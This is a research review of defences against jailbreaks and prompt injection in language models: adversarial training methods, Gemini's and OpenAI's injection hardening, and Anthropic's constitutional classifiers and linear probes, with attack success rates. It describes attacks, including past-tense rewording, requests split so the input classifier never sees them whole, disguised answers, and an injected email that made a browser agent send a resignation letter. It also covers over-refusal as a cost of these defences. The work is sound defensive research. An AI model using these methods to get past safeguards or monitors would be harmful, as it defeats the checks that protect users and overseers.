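Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, use a related method that has no inner step. Their training disrupts the activations that lead to harmful answers, whatever prompt produced them. They keep a frozen copy of the original model and compare its activations with those of the model in training. On harmful text, the loss is:

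rerouting loss = max(0, cosine similarity between the original and new activations)

The loss reaches zero when the two sets of activations are unrelated. The model can then no longer continue the harmful text as it normally would, and it produces nonsense or a refusal. On ordinary text, a second loss does the opposite:

retain loss = distance between the original and new activations

Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss, then gradually shifts weight to the other loss until the two are equal. The harmful training text includes answers without the requests that led to them. If the requests were present, the model might refuse, and its activations would not be the ones the researchers wanted to disrupt. For Llama 3, the ordinary text also includes refusals, so that the model keeps its ability to refuse.

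In one test, the researchers gave Llama 3 8B the opening of a harmful answer. From layer 10 onwards, its activations moved sharply away from the original model's as it processed this opening, before it had written anything. Across ten tests, some of which used attacks absent from the training data, the average attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8%.

The method uses a distinction that already exists in the original model's activations. Zou and colleagues also trained simple probes on the same text to detect harmful answers from these activations and stop them. For Llama 3 8B, a linear probe reduced the average attack success rate across five tests from 32.6% to 9.0%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers at a similar rate of over-refusal. Much of the protection was therefore available without changing the model's activations. However, the comparison may overstate the probe's protection,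 because the attackers did not know there was a probe to evade.

A later method, from *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025), restores the inner step. Models usually refuse plain harmful requests, so the activations on those requests may contain little information about dangerous behaviour. The method therefore uses attacks to produce more informative harmful activations and trains the model to separate them from harmless ones.

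### Safe answers and correct labels

Developers adversarially train an image classifier so that it still gives the correct label after an attacker changes the image. Hu and colleagues explain that adversarial training for chat models aims instead for "output safety", which means the model should avoid harmful answers whatever the prompt. The prompt matters mainly because it can trigger such answers.

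A model could therefore reduce the loss by working out the meaning of a disguised request, or by refusing any prompt that contains a strange string of characters. A lower attack success rate would not show which of these it had learned.

Yu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on the same requests with and without ReFAT's attacks. Both versions answered 88.4% of 100 harmless XSTest prompts held out from training. Attacks using search-generated strings succeeded 57.5% of the time against the version with ordinary refusal training and 16.6% against the ReFAT version. For attacks in which a second model reworded the request, the rates were 43.4% and 21.8%. Because both versions answered the same share of harmless prompts, a general rise in refusals of plain prompts cannot explain ReFAT's advantage.

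This makes better recognition more plausible, but the harmless prompts were not disguised. The ReFAT model might still have learned to treat odd wording as suspicious. To rule this out, researchers would need to put harmless requests in the same disguises, as Wei and colleagues did when they found that Claude v1.3 refused even harmless role play.

Yu and colleagues argue that removing the refusal direction forces the model to judge harm from other signs. In their examples, the trained model refused requests or explained their dangers even with the direction removed. But that direction may reflect harm, refusal or both, so the model may have learned a second way to recognise harm or only a second way to refuse. Some attacks still worked by leading the model to answer in another language or in slang.

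### What changes in the activations

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared the activations of three versions of Llama 2 7B Chat: the original, one with adversarial training on embeddings, and one with an earlier form of latent adversarial training (LAT) that altered activations at a single layer. They paired 100 harmful instructions with 100 harmless ones and subtracted the activations within each pair. They then used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which a set of measurements varies most, to see how concentrated the differences were in a few directions.

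| Version | Variance along the top two directions | Refusals after removing the model's own refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% | 20% |
| Adversarial training on embeddings | 49% | 38% |
| Latent adversarial training | 74% | 17% |

LAT concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless instructions in fewer directions, while training on embeddings left the structure of that difference mostly unchanged. The concentration did not make refusal harder to remove. When the researchers removed the LAT model's refusal direction, it refused slightly less often than the original, although the gap is within the margin of error.

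In plots of the activations, harmful and harmless instructions also appeared to overlap more after LAT. If adversarial training had improved the model's recognition of harm, one might expect less overlap. But the plots showed only two dimensions, and the model could have separated the instructions along others. The pairs were also poorly matched. For example, one harmful instruction was to write a script to exploit software, while a harmless one was to give tips on staying healthy, so some of the measured differences probably came from topic. The study covers one small model from 2023, and it does not separate harmfulness from refusal as Zhao and colleagues later did.

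*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) finds that attacks spread over several messages may leave a model's harmfulness signal intact and change a partly separate refusal signal. Strengthening either signal could stop an attack, so adversarial training could work by making refusal harder to suppress, even if the model got no better at recognising harm.

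## Does adversarial training protect against attacks it did not include?

Adversarial training protects against some attacks that it did not include, mostly those similar to the ones it did. A model can resist almost every string found by automated search and still answer the same request when it is phrased in ordinary wording that the training did not cover. Training on a wider range of prompts helps, but it is less clear how far the improvement extends to new kinds of attack, because many studies train and test with the same attack methods. The most resistant models also tend to refuse more harmless requests.

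### Five attacks on the same models

In February 2026, Hu and colleagues compared several kinds of adversarial training. Continuous training, which uses attacks on a prompt's embeddings, reduced the success rate of search-generated strings against Llama 3 8B from 39% to 4%. It did little against natural-sounding prompts from a diffusion language model. Those prompts still worked for 88% of harmful requests.

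The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests for which each attack produced at least one answer that an automated judge scored as harmful. "Random changes" alters the text of a request at random, and "resampling" sends the unchanged request many times. "Any attack" counts a request if at least one of the five attacks worked. DAT (distributional adversarial training) is the researchers' own method. The last column gives the percentage of XSTest's harmless but alarming-looking prompts that the model answered.

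| Training | Search | Rewording | Random changes | Resampling | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 8B** | | | | | | | |
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Latent | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| Continuous | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
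| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| **Qwen 2.5 14B** | | | | | | | |
| None | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| Continuous | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| MixAT | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

An attacker can try all five attacks and needs only one to work, so the average success rate understates the risk. The five attacks succeeded 21% of the time on average against Llama with continuous training, but at least one of them worked for 88 of the 100 requests.

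Continuous training did generalise to one kind of attack it did not include. It used only numerical changes to embeddings, but it almost eliminated the success of random changes to text, which had previously worked for 99% of requests. Neither continuous nor latent training prepared the models for the diffusion prompts, which differ from the original requests in more than small details.

### Two ways for training to miss an attack

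Hu and colleagues explain this pattern by splitting the error into two parts. The inner step of adversarial training may miss the most damaging change to a prompt, which they call the optimisation error. The training prompts may also cover too little of the range of possible harmful prompts, which they call the approximation error. Most earlier methods tried to reduce the optimisation error and kept a small, fixed set of training prompts.

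Suppose that 80% of harmful prompts are commands and 20% are questions about history. A model trained to refuse harmful prompts using only commands answers 1% of the commands and 90% of the questions. Its overall failure rate is 18.8%, but a developer who tests it only on commands will see 1%. Searching more effectively for changes to the commands during training cannot fix the model's failures on the questions.

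Leading models of 2024 also became much more likely to answer harmful requests when these were reworded as questions about the past. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests this way, with up to 20 attempts per request. According to a GPT-4 judge, the success rate rose from 1% for the plain requests to 88% against GPT-4o, and from 0% to 53% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Against R2D2, which was adversarially trained on search-generated strings, it rose from 23% to 98%. Success rates for the reworded requests were lower with a second judge (65% for GPT-4o and 56% for R2D2), but the increases were still large.

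Future-tense questions were less effective, succeeding 61% of the time against GPT-4o and 5% of the time against Claude. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may have contained more harmful requests about the future than about the past, or that models treat historical questions as more innocent. In successful attacks on OpenAI's o1 models, the model noted in its reasoning summary that the question might be harmful, but often answered anyway because the question was about history.

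Training on the missing kind of prompt fixed the problem but made the model refuse more harmless prompts. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of past-tense harmful requests mixed with ordinary conversations, then tested it on 50 other harmful topics. When refusals made up 2% of the data, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and over-refusal on borderline harmless prompts rose from 3% to 6%. At 5%, the attack never succeeded, but the model refused 22% of the harmless prompts. This training repairs a gap that someone has already found and does not help find others.

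### Generating the missing prompts

DAT searches for such gaps automatically. Unlike an ordinary chat model, a diffusion language model can fill in missing text at any position, so it can work backwards from an answer to prompts that might have led to it. Hu and colleagues started with 100 harmful requests and the opening of a harmful answer to each. They used a diffusion model to write 1,000 prompts for each answer, tested them on the model they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 most effective prompts per answer. They then applied continuous adversarial training to these 1,600 prompts, so the method targets both kinds of error.

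A theorem supports the use of generated prompts:

|*R*(real prompts) − *R*(generated prompts)| ≤ 2*Mε*

*R* is the average worst-case loss, and *M* is the loss's largest possible size. *ε* measures how much the generated prompts differ from real ones. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of prompts, averaged over harmful answers. If *M* is 10 and *ε* is 0.05, the two averages differ by at most 1.

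The theorem is useful only if *ε* is small, which nobody can check directly because nobody knows the true distribution of harmful prompts. The loss also has no maximum, because Hu and colleagues removed the limits used in earlier continuous training. Most importantly, the bound concerns an average. With *ε* at 0.05, a kind of prompt that makes up 5% of real harmful prompts could be absent from the generated ones, and an attacker could use only that kind.

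The experiments are more persuasive. When the researchers increased the number of generated prompts per harmful request from 1 to 16, the success rate of diffusion prompts against Llama fell from 54% to 22%, while XSTest scores stayed at around 40%. The main results show 32% for the same attack with 16 prompts, so the exact figure depends on the training run or its settings, but this variation is too small to explain the whole drop.

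The effectiveness of the training prompts mattered as much as their number. Hu and colleagues also trained a model on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 prompts for each request. They compared it with the model trained on the 16 most effective, adjusting the comparison so that both models answered the same number of harmless prompts. Diffusion prompts succeeded 61% of the time against the model trained on the least effective prompts, compared with 22% against the other. Training on a single effective prompt per request gave more protection than training on 16 ineffective ones.

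Training only on natural prompts is not enough either. The model trained without the numerical attacks ("diffusion prompts only" in the table) resisted most diffusion prompts, but random changes to the text still worked for 88% of requests.

However, DAT had already been trained on prompts made with the same diffusion technique, although for different harmful requests. Almost all of its large advantage in the worst case comes from this attack. On Llama, it did slightly worse than continuous training against search-generated strings (8% compared with 4%) and slightly better against rewording (8% compared with 13%). The results show that developers can fix a known weakness without creating others, which is useful, but they provide little evidence about weaknesses that no one has thought of.

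DAT made the models refuse many more harmless prompts. The share of XSTest prompts that Llama answered fell from 66% to 46%. Continuous training alone caused the same drop, so the generated prompts did not make it worse. They may have made it worse on Qwen, where the share fell from 75% to 54% with continuous training alone and to 46% with DAT. Circuit breakers appear to avoid the problem, but their training data included XSTest, so their score is not comparable.

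### A retest with a stronger attacker

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, October 2026) retested the DAT models that Hu and colleagues had released. At least one attack succeeded for 47% of requests against Llama and 44% against Qwen, up from 36% and 18% in the original study. Most of the difference came from rewording, which succeeded for 38% of requests against Llama and 35% against Qwen, up from 8% and 0%.

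The attacker was probably stronger in the retest. Rewording succeeded against Qwen without adversarial training 92% of the time, compared with 45% in the original test. DAT therefore still provided a lot of protection, but its apparent immunity to rewording depended on how strong the attacker was.

In the retest, the Qwen version of DAT gave the same reply in 99.66% of 100,000 answers to plain harmful requests. All of its flat refusals on XSTest read "Sorry, I can't do that." DAT had made this sentence more likely than it was in the original model, and other ways of refusing much less likely. When the researchers supplied the first eight tokens of a harmful answer, the model no longer refused directly. It complied in a minority of cases and otherwise stopped abruptly or repeated meaningless text. The broken text is safe, but it suggests that the model had learned to produce a set refusal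 and not to correct itself once a harmful answer had begun.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues propose a method that uses the model as its own teacher. A frozen copy reads the plain harmful request, which it would normally refuse, while the model in training reads a disguised version and writes an answer. At each token of that answer, the training compares the two sets of predictions:

loss = average of KL(predictions after the disguised prompt ‖ predictions after the plain prompt)

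Reducing this loss makes the model treat a disguised request more like the undisguised one. This is closer to recognising the request than learning a fixed refusal would be, because the target depends on the meaning of the undisguised request. The training uses only answers that a judge labels harmful, and a second loss keeps the model's answers to ordinary prompts close to its original answers.

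| Model and training | Rewording | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none | 70% | 99% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, DAT | 38% | 15% | 47% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, self-distillation | 0% | 0% | 8% | 44.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, none | 92% | 98% | 100% | 84.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, DAT | 35% | 11% | 44% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, self-distillation | 3% | 11% | 14% | 31.2% |
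| Qwen 2.5 14B, both | 0% | 1% | 1% | 35.2% |

The training data contained every attack method used in the test, applied to different harmful requests, so the low worst-case rates do not show that the model resists methods it was not trained on.

Over-refusal also suggests that recognition was far from perfect. XSTest includes harmless prompts that use words such as "kill" in an innocent sense. Qwen originally refused 8% of these prompts, compared with 20% after DAT and 68% after self-distillation. The self-distilled model once called terminating a Python process inappropriate and then explained how to do it. Akhondzadeh and colleagues take such errors as a sign that the model is sensitive to surface cues, but add that the errors do not show what it learned.

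### Breadth of skills and number of examples

Researchers can also widen the training data by studying how existing jailbreaks work. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, propose that new jailbreaks mostly recombine old skills, such as giving a request an academic pretext. If so, a developer could prepare for future attacks by training a model on many combinations of the skills attackers already use.

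The researchers tested the first part of this idea by splitting the attacks by date. They used language models to extract 16,901 skills from 32 papers published between November 2022 and November 2024. They built a dictionary of about 397 basic skills from attacks before 15 August 2024, then tried to describe the skills in later attacks using only this dictionary. According to *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, five to seven basic skills were usually enough to describe a later one. The descriptions became more accurate as the dictionary covered more attacks, then levelled off, which suggests that new papers were adding fewer new ideas.

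A good description after the fact is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. Nearly 400 skills can form about 5 trillion sets of six, so a dictionary of them could describe many attacks that nobody could have predicted from it. The later attacks also cover only about three months, and researchers who publish that close together often build on the same earlier work.

Dabas and colleagues tested protection more directly by training Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B on harmful requests rewritten with combinations of basic skills. The models became substantially more resistant to attacks from after the cutoff, including those spread over several messages, and over-refusal stayed low. The trained open model did better than OpenAI's o4-mini against most attack families. Covering more skills helped more than adding examples, and training on deeper combinations helped against more complex attacks.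 Such training could address the weakness to combined disguises that Shida and colleagues found in gpt-oss-20b.

More examples can even do harm if they repeat the same idea. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more prompt injections left AI agents easier to hijack. A large collection of successful attacks may repeat one attack many times, so the number of attacks is a poor measure of what the training covers.

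A defence may also work without any jailbreaks in its training data. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) strengthens or weakens selected attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens. It rejected 96.4% of attacks when its harmful training examples were all plain requests, and 96.6% when they also included human-written jailbreaks and search-generated strings. Over-refusal was about 10% in both cases.

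This result is consistent with the evidence that models already represent many disguised requests as harmful. If they do, training on plain requests may be enough to connect that representation to refusal. But the 96% is an average over attacks, and the results for continuous training show that one attack can nearly always work even when the average is good.

### Does model size help?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024, revised 2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues studied whether larger models generalise better. They tested models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly after turning them into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam or judging which of two answers is less harmful. The attacks added a short string of tokens that did not change the correct label. A classifier that still gives the right label has recognised the category despite the attack,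 so these tests are better evidence of recognition than refusal rates are.

Making a model larger did not, on its own, reliably protect it from attack. On film reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the same attack worked better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

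Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from over 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, so they learned more from each example. They still needed more total computation because each round required more.

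Howe and colleagues then changed the attack after training:

- Training on a strong search method also protected models of all sizes against a weaker one.
- Training on random strings gave small models some protection against the strong search, reducing its success rate from over 95% to below 75%, but larger models gained little.
- When the string moved from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, while some smaller ones stopped improving.
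- When the string moved to the beginning, no model reliably kept its protection.

In the last two tests, the attacker used the same search method and changed only the position of the string. Large models resisted the attack when the string moved slightly but not when it moved far, so greater size seems to widen the range of attacks that training protects against, though that range is still limited. The researchers ran the last test only once for each model because of its cost.

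In the same study, doubling the computation used by both attacker and defender increased the attack success rate against a model of fixed size. Larger models, however, took more computation to attack. If that trend continues, defending a model could eventually take less computation than attacking it. This forecast is tentative because it extrapolates from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters, and the clearest results come from spam detection.

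### Gemini and prompt injection

Developers of commercial models face the same problem with prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 against these attacks. The company created varied conversations in which the model used tools such as email, then inserted injections that had succeeded against the model. It generated responses that ignored the injections and carried out the users' requests, then fine-tuned Gemini on them. It also used reinforcement learning.

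To test generalisation, the company included an email tool in the training data but left out a calendar tool. Three automated attackers then tried to make the model send out a user's passport number. Two searched for attacks written in natural language, and the third searched for strings of random tokens.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
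|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (natural language) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic (natural language) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search (random tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell by 47 percentage points, and much of the protection carried over to the calendar. But the pattern resembles the one Hu and colleagues found. Training almost stopped the random-string attacks and did much less against natural-language attacks, and the strongest attack on the calendar hardly weakened.

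The comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model. Google DeepMind suspects its greater capability made it more vulnerable, since a model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's instructions better. The company had not seen robustness improve as successive versions of Gemini became more capable.

Adversarial training looked far more effective when tested on old attacks. The success rate of 1,799 prompts optimised against Gemini 2.0 fell from 92% to 18%, even though none of the tools in these prompts had appeared in training. Google DeepMind acknowledges that this test alone would have led it to overestimate the model's robustness. Even the stronger tests used the same three attack algorithms as the training, so the calendar test changed only the setting, not the kind of attack. The company calls the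 protection against unknown attacks "unquantifiable".

In the hardest case, TAP on the calendar, adding a warning to the prompt not to reveal private information did more than training. The warning reduced TAP's success rate to 10.8% for Gemini 2.0, and training and the warning together reduced it to 6.2% for Gemini 2.5. The drawback of the warning is that users sometimes want an agent to share private information with someone they trust.

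### OpenAI's automated attackers

Developers can also keep searching for new attacks and retrain whenever they find one. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this approach for an agent that operates a web browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. This attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can then revise the injection several times before submitting it. OpenAI does not show users the agent's full reasoning, so its own attacker has an advantage over outsiders.

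In one example, the attacker planted an email that made the agent send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. The attacker also found strategies that human testers had missed. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on a class of attacks found this way and released it in December 2025. It did not report attack success rates from before and after the training, and it considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

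OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a later automated attacker, which the company uses to find and fix weaknesses before wider release. An early version discovered a new class of direct prompt injections. The Hacker News (2026) reports that these succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but against an attack class that OpenAI already knew about. The two models also differ in other ways, so adversarial training may not account for all of the improvement.

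Indirect attacks, which arrive through other material, remain harder to stop than direct ones. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. Indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, and 2.94% and 3.32% of the time against two related models. At Sol's rate, an attacker who made 20 independent indirect attempts would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once.

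These rates partly measure resistance to an attacker that OpenAI had used to improve its models, and other attackers may use different methods. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which the attacker uses a plausible story to persuade the target to cooperate. An email written this way may contain no odd string or obvious command that a model could learn to ignore, so the agent has to judge whether the request makes sense given what the user asked for.

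## How do input classifiers and internal probes work, and how much do they stop?

An input classifier is a separate model that checks whether a prompt is malicious before the main model answers. A linear probe makes the same check using the main model's activations. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best documented example. The first version reduced the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, and the second needs much less compute to run. Skilled attackers have still found universal jailbreaks against some versions, and most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own safeguards.

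### From written rules to training prompts

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that sets out which content to block and which to allow. For chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues restricted topics such as purifying controlled chemicals and permitted topics such as high-school chemistry. They turned the rules into training data in four steps:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to be useful but not to avoid harm, wrote requests covering all the topics.
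2. The same model wrote harmful and harmless answers, and another model filtered out accidental refusals.
3. Automated transformations changed the form of the examples but not their meaning, for instance by translating them, paraphrasing them or adding known jailbreak techniques.
4. The researchers added a pool of ordinary harmless requests.

A transformed example keeps its original label, so the classifier learns that a harmful request is still harmful in another language. This resembles adversarial training, except that the classifier is trained to output the correct label rather than a refusal.

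The harmless rules covered permitted chemistry, everyday topics and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID. The last group counted as harmless because this classifier only had to catch harmful chemistry requests, and other safeguards could deal with fake IDs. Training on data from the harmless rules improved robustness by more than 40%, and leaving out any of the three groups made the classifiers worse. Without this data, a classifier could do well in training by flagging anything that mentions chemicals.

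Classifiers also worked better when the researchers built them from a base model than from one already trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this training gives a model broad ideas about harm, such as treating all talk of explosives as dangerous, which conflict with the classifier's narrower rules. But a model trained only to be helpful was also a worse starting point than the base model, so harmlessness training may not be the only cause.

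### How the classifiers score text

The first system had two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier read the prompt inside instructions that described the task, then predicted whether the next words should call the conversation harmful. Its score was the probability it gave to "harmful".

Sharma and colleagues also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a secret code with the model, whatever the coded message contained. Some blocks therefore show only that the classifier has recognised a way of hiding harmful content.

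The output classifier reads the answer without the prompt. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate crosses a threshold. Its training loss is:

loss = *λ* × (next-token prediction loss) + sum over all positions of −ln *p*(correct label, given the answer so far)

The first part, with weight *λ*, helps preserve what the model has already learned about language. The second part rewards the classifier for detecting harmful answers early. In a test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, an AI grader found that the system had cut off 117 answers only after harmful information had appeared.

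### Setting the threshold

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits:

- The system could refuse at most 0.5 percentage points more multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.
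- It could wrongly flag at most 5% of WildChat's single-turn prompts.
- It could refuse at most 5 percentage points more prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

These limits help explain why harmless training data improves robustness. Suppose a classifier gives many ordinary chemistry questions a score of 0.7. To avoid blocking them, the developer must set the threshold above 0.7, so every attack that scores 0.6 gets through. If better training lowers the scores of the ordinary questions to 0.3, the developer can set the threshold at 0.5 and catch those attacks without blocking more users.

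### Results of the first system

The 86% and 4.4% success rates come from attacks meant to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical weapons. The attacks included 5,681 prompts made with techniques that were not among the training transformations. No single technique got answers to all ten questions.

In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals were 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, a difference of about 19 conversations that was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

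False alarms were more common on subjects close to the restricted topic. The classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of real conversations about chemistry. They also flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a very difficult science test, but only 1.5% of those in MMLU, an easier test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness. This suggests that some false alarms happen because the classifiers aren't capable enough at chemistry, and that more capable ones could recognise harm more accurately.

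Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each part of an earlier prototype contributed, using a sample of prompts written by human attackers:

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | about 16% |
| Harmlessness training | about 14% |
| Harmlessness training and input classifier | 2% |
| Harmlessness training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The input classifier stopped most of the attacks that harmlessness training had missed. But the attackers had written these prompts to evade the whole system, often by changing the question so much that even the unprotected model gave no useful answer, so the small effect of harmlessness training may not hold for plainer requests.

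### Human attackers and the public demonstration

Before the automated tests, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype for rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They looked for a universal jailbreak that would work on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The best report answered five questions in similar detail, and the best participant answered six by combining several reports. The most successful attackers often exploited the automated grading, for example by submitting very long answers that earned marks without being very useful.

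However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so this test shows only what an impractically strict system can stop. The test also revealed a flaw in the surrounding software that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier flagged an answer, so harmful text could reach users even when the classifier had correctly recognised it.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demonstration with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 participants who passed at least one level spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 conversations. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the last two. One had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that Anthropic considered borderline.

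The participants had an automated grader that told them when an answer was detailed enough, and a real attacker wouldn't have one. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could update them and investigate suspicious accounts. But real attackers may have more than a week.

Sharma and colleagues estimate how much unreliable answers would hinder a project with many steps, all of which must succeed. They assume that an attacker completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a partial one. If the safeguards allow full answers to 60% of questions and partial answers to the rest, the average chance of completing a step is:

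0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

If a project takes 50 independent steps, the chance of completing it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, with an unprotected model and 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million, with a protected one. The benefit of protection could be much smaller in practice because people can retry failed steps and consult other sources, and an attacker with a universal jailbreak would get full answers throughout.

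### Judging the prompt and answer together

Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses in the original design. Some attackers scattered a request across harmless-looking material and had the main model reassemble it, so the input classifier never received the request in one piece. Others had the model answer in disguised language that appeared harmless when an output classifier checked it without the prompt.

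The disguises also made the main model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, but two of these attacks reduced its score to 32.3% and 49%. The gap between the two scores worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers might find disguises that weaken the model less.

The solution was an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt alone and then keeps checking the prompt and answer together as the model writes. The existing input classifier could do this without any special training. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the original pair of classifiers because a larger model had to process the answers.

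To compare the designs, Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with each answer scoring at least half the marks of an unprotected model's. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the original design and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to discover. One of the two attacks on the exchange classifier also worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to discover.

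### A cheaper system in two stages

A cascade saves computation by using a small classifier to decide which conversations a larger one should read. In the researchers' version, the small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. The combined cost, compared with running the large classifier on everything, was therefore:

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

Newer, more efficient models brought the total reduction in computation to a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier. A false alarm in the first stage only adds some computation, so the first threshold can be low. But an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

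Red-teamers in the bounty programme found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. None produced fully detailed answers to all eight questions. According to a footnote, however, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty results therefore understate what the most skilled attackers could do.

### How the linear probe works

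The guarded model has to compute its activations anyway, so a linear probe can reuse them at almost no cost. Cunningham and colleagues join the activations from every layer at token *t* into one long list, *ψₜ*, and calculate:

*zₜ* = *W* · *ψₜ* + *b*

*p*(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*zₜ*))

Training sets the constant *b* and the weights *W*, one for each activation. A score *z* of 0 means a 50% probability of harm, a score of 2 means 88% and a score of −3 means 5%. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, computing the score takes about 377,000 operations per token, while even a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would take about 8 billion.

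Two changes to the training made the probe much better. The first was smoothing, which replaces each score with the average over the last 16 tokens:

*z̄ₜ* = (*zₜ* + *zₜ*₋₁ + … + *zₜ*₋₁₅) / 16

If one word scores 12 and the other 15 score −3 each, the average is about −2.1, so one high-scoring word does not trigger a flag by itself. In use, the system keeps a running average instead, because this requires storing only one number.

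The second change was a weighted loss. Each training label applies to a whole conversation, but a harmful conversation may begin innocently. If all tokens counted equally, training would push up the scores for innocent openings whenever something harmful followed. The researchers therefore give more weight to the tokens with the highest scores:

loss = sum over *t* of *wₜ* × (−ln *p*(correct label at *t*))

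*wₜ* = exp(*z̄ₜ*/*τ*) / (sum over all positions *s* of exp(*z̄ₛ*/*τ*))

The setting *τ*, which was 1 in their experiments, controls how strongly the loss focuses on high scores. Here are two invented conversations with four positions each:

| Conversation | Smoothed scores | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful after an innocent opening | −3, −3, 2, 3 | 0.2%, 0.2%, 27%, 73% |
| Harmless, with one false alarm | −3, −3, −3, 2 | 0.7%, 0.7%, 0.7%, 98% |

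In the first conversation, the correctly low scores for the opening have almost no effect on training. In the second, training mainly corrects the false alarm. This suits a system in which a single flag ends the answer.

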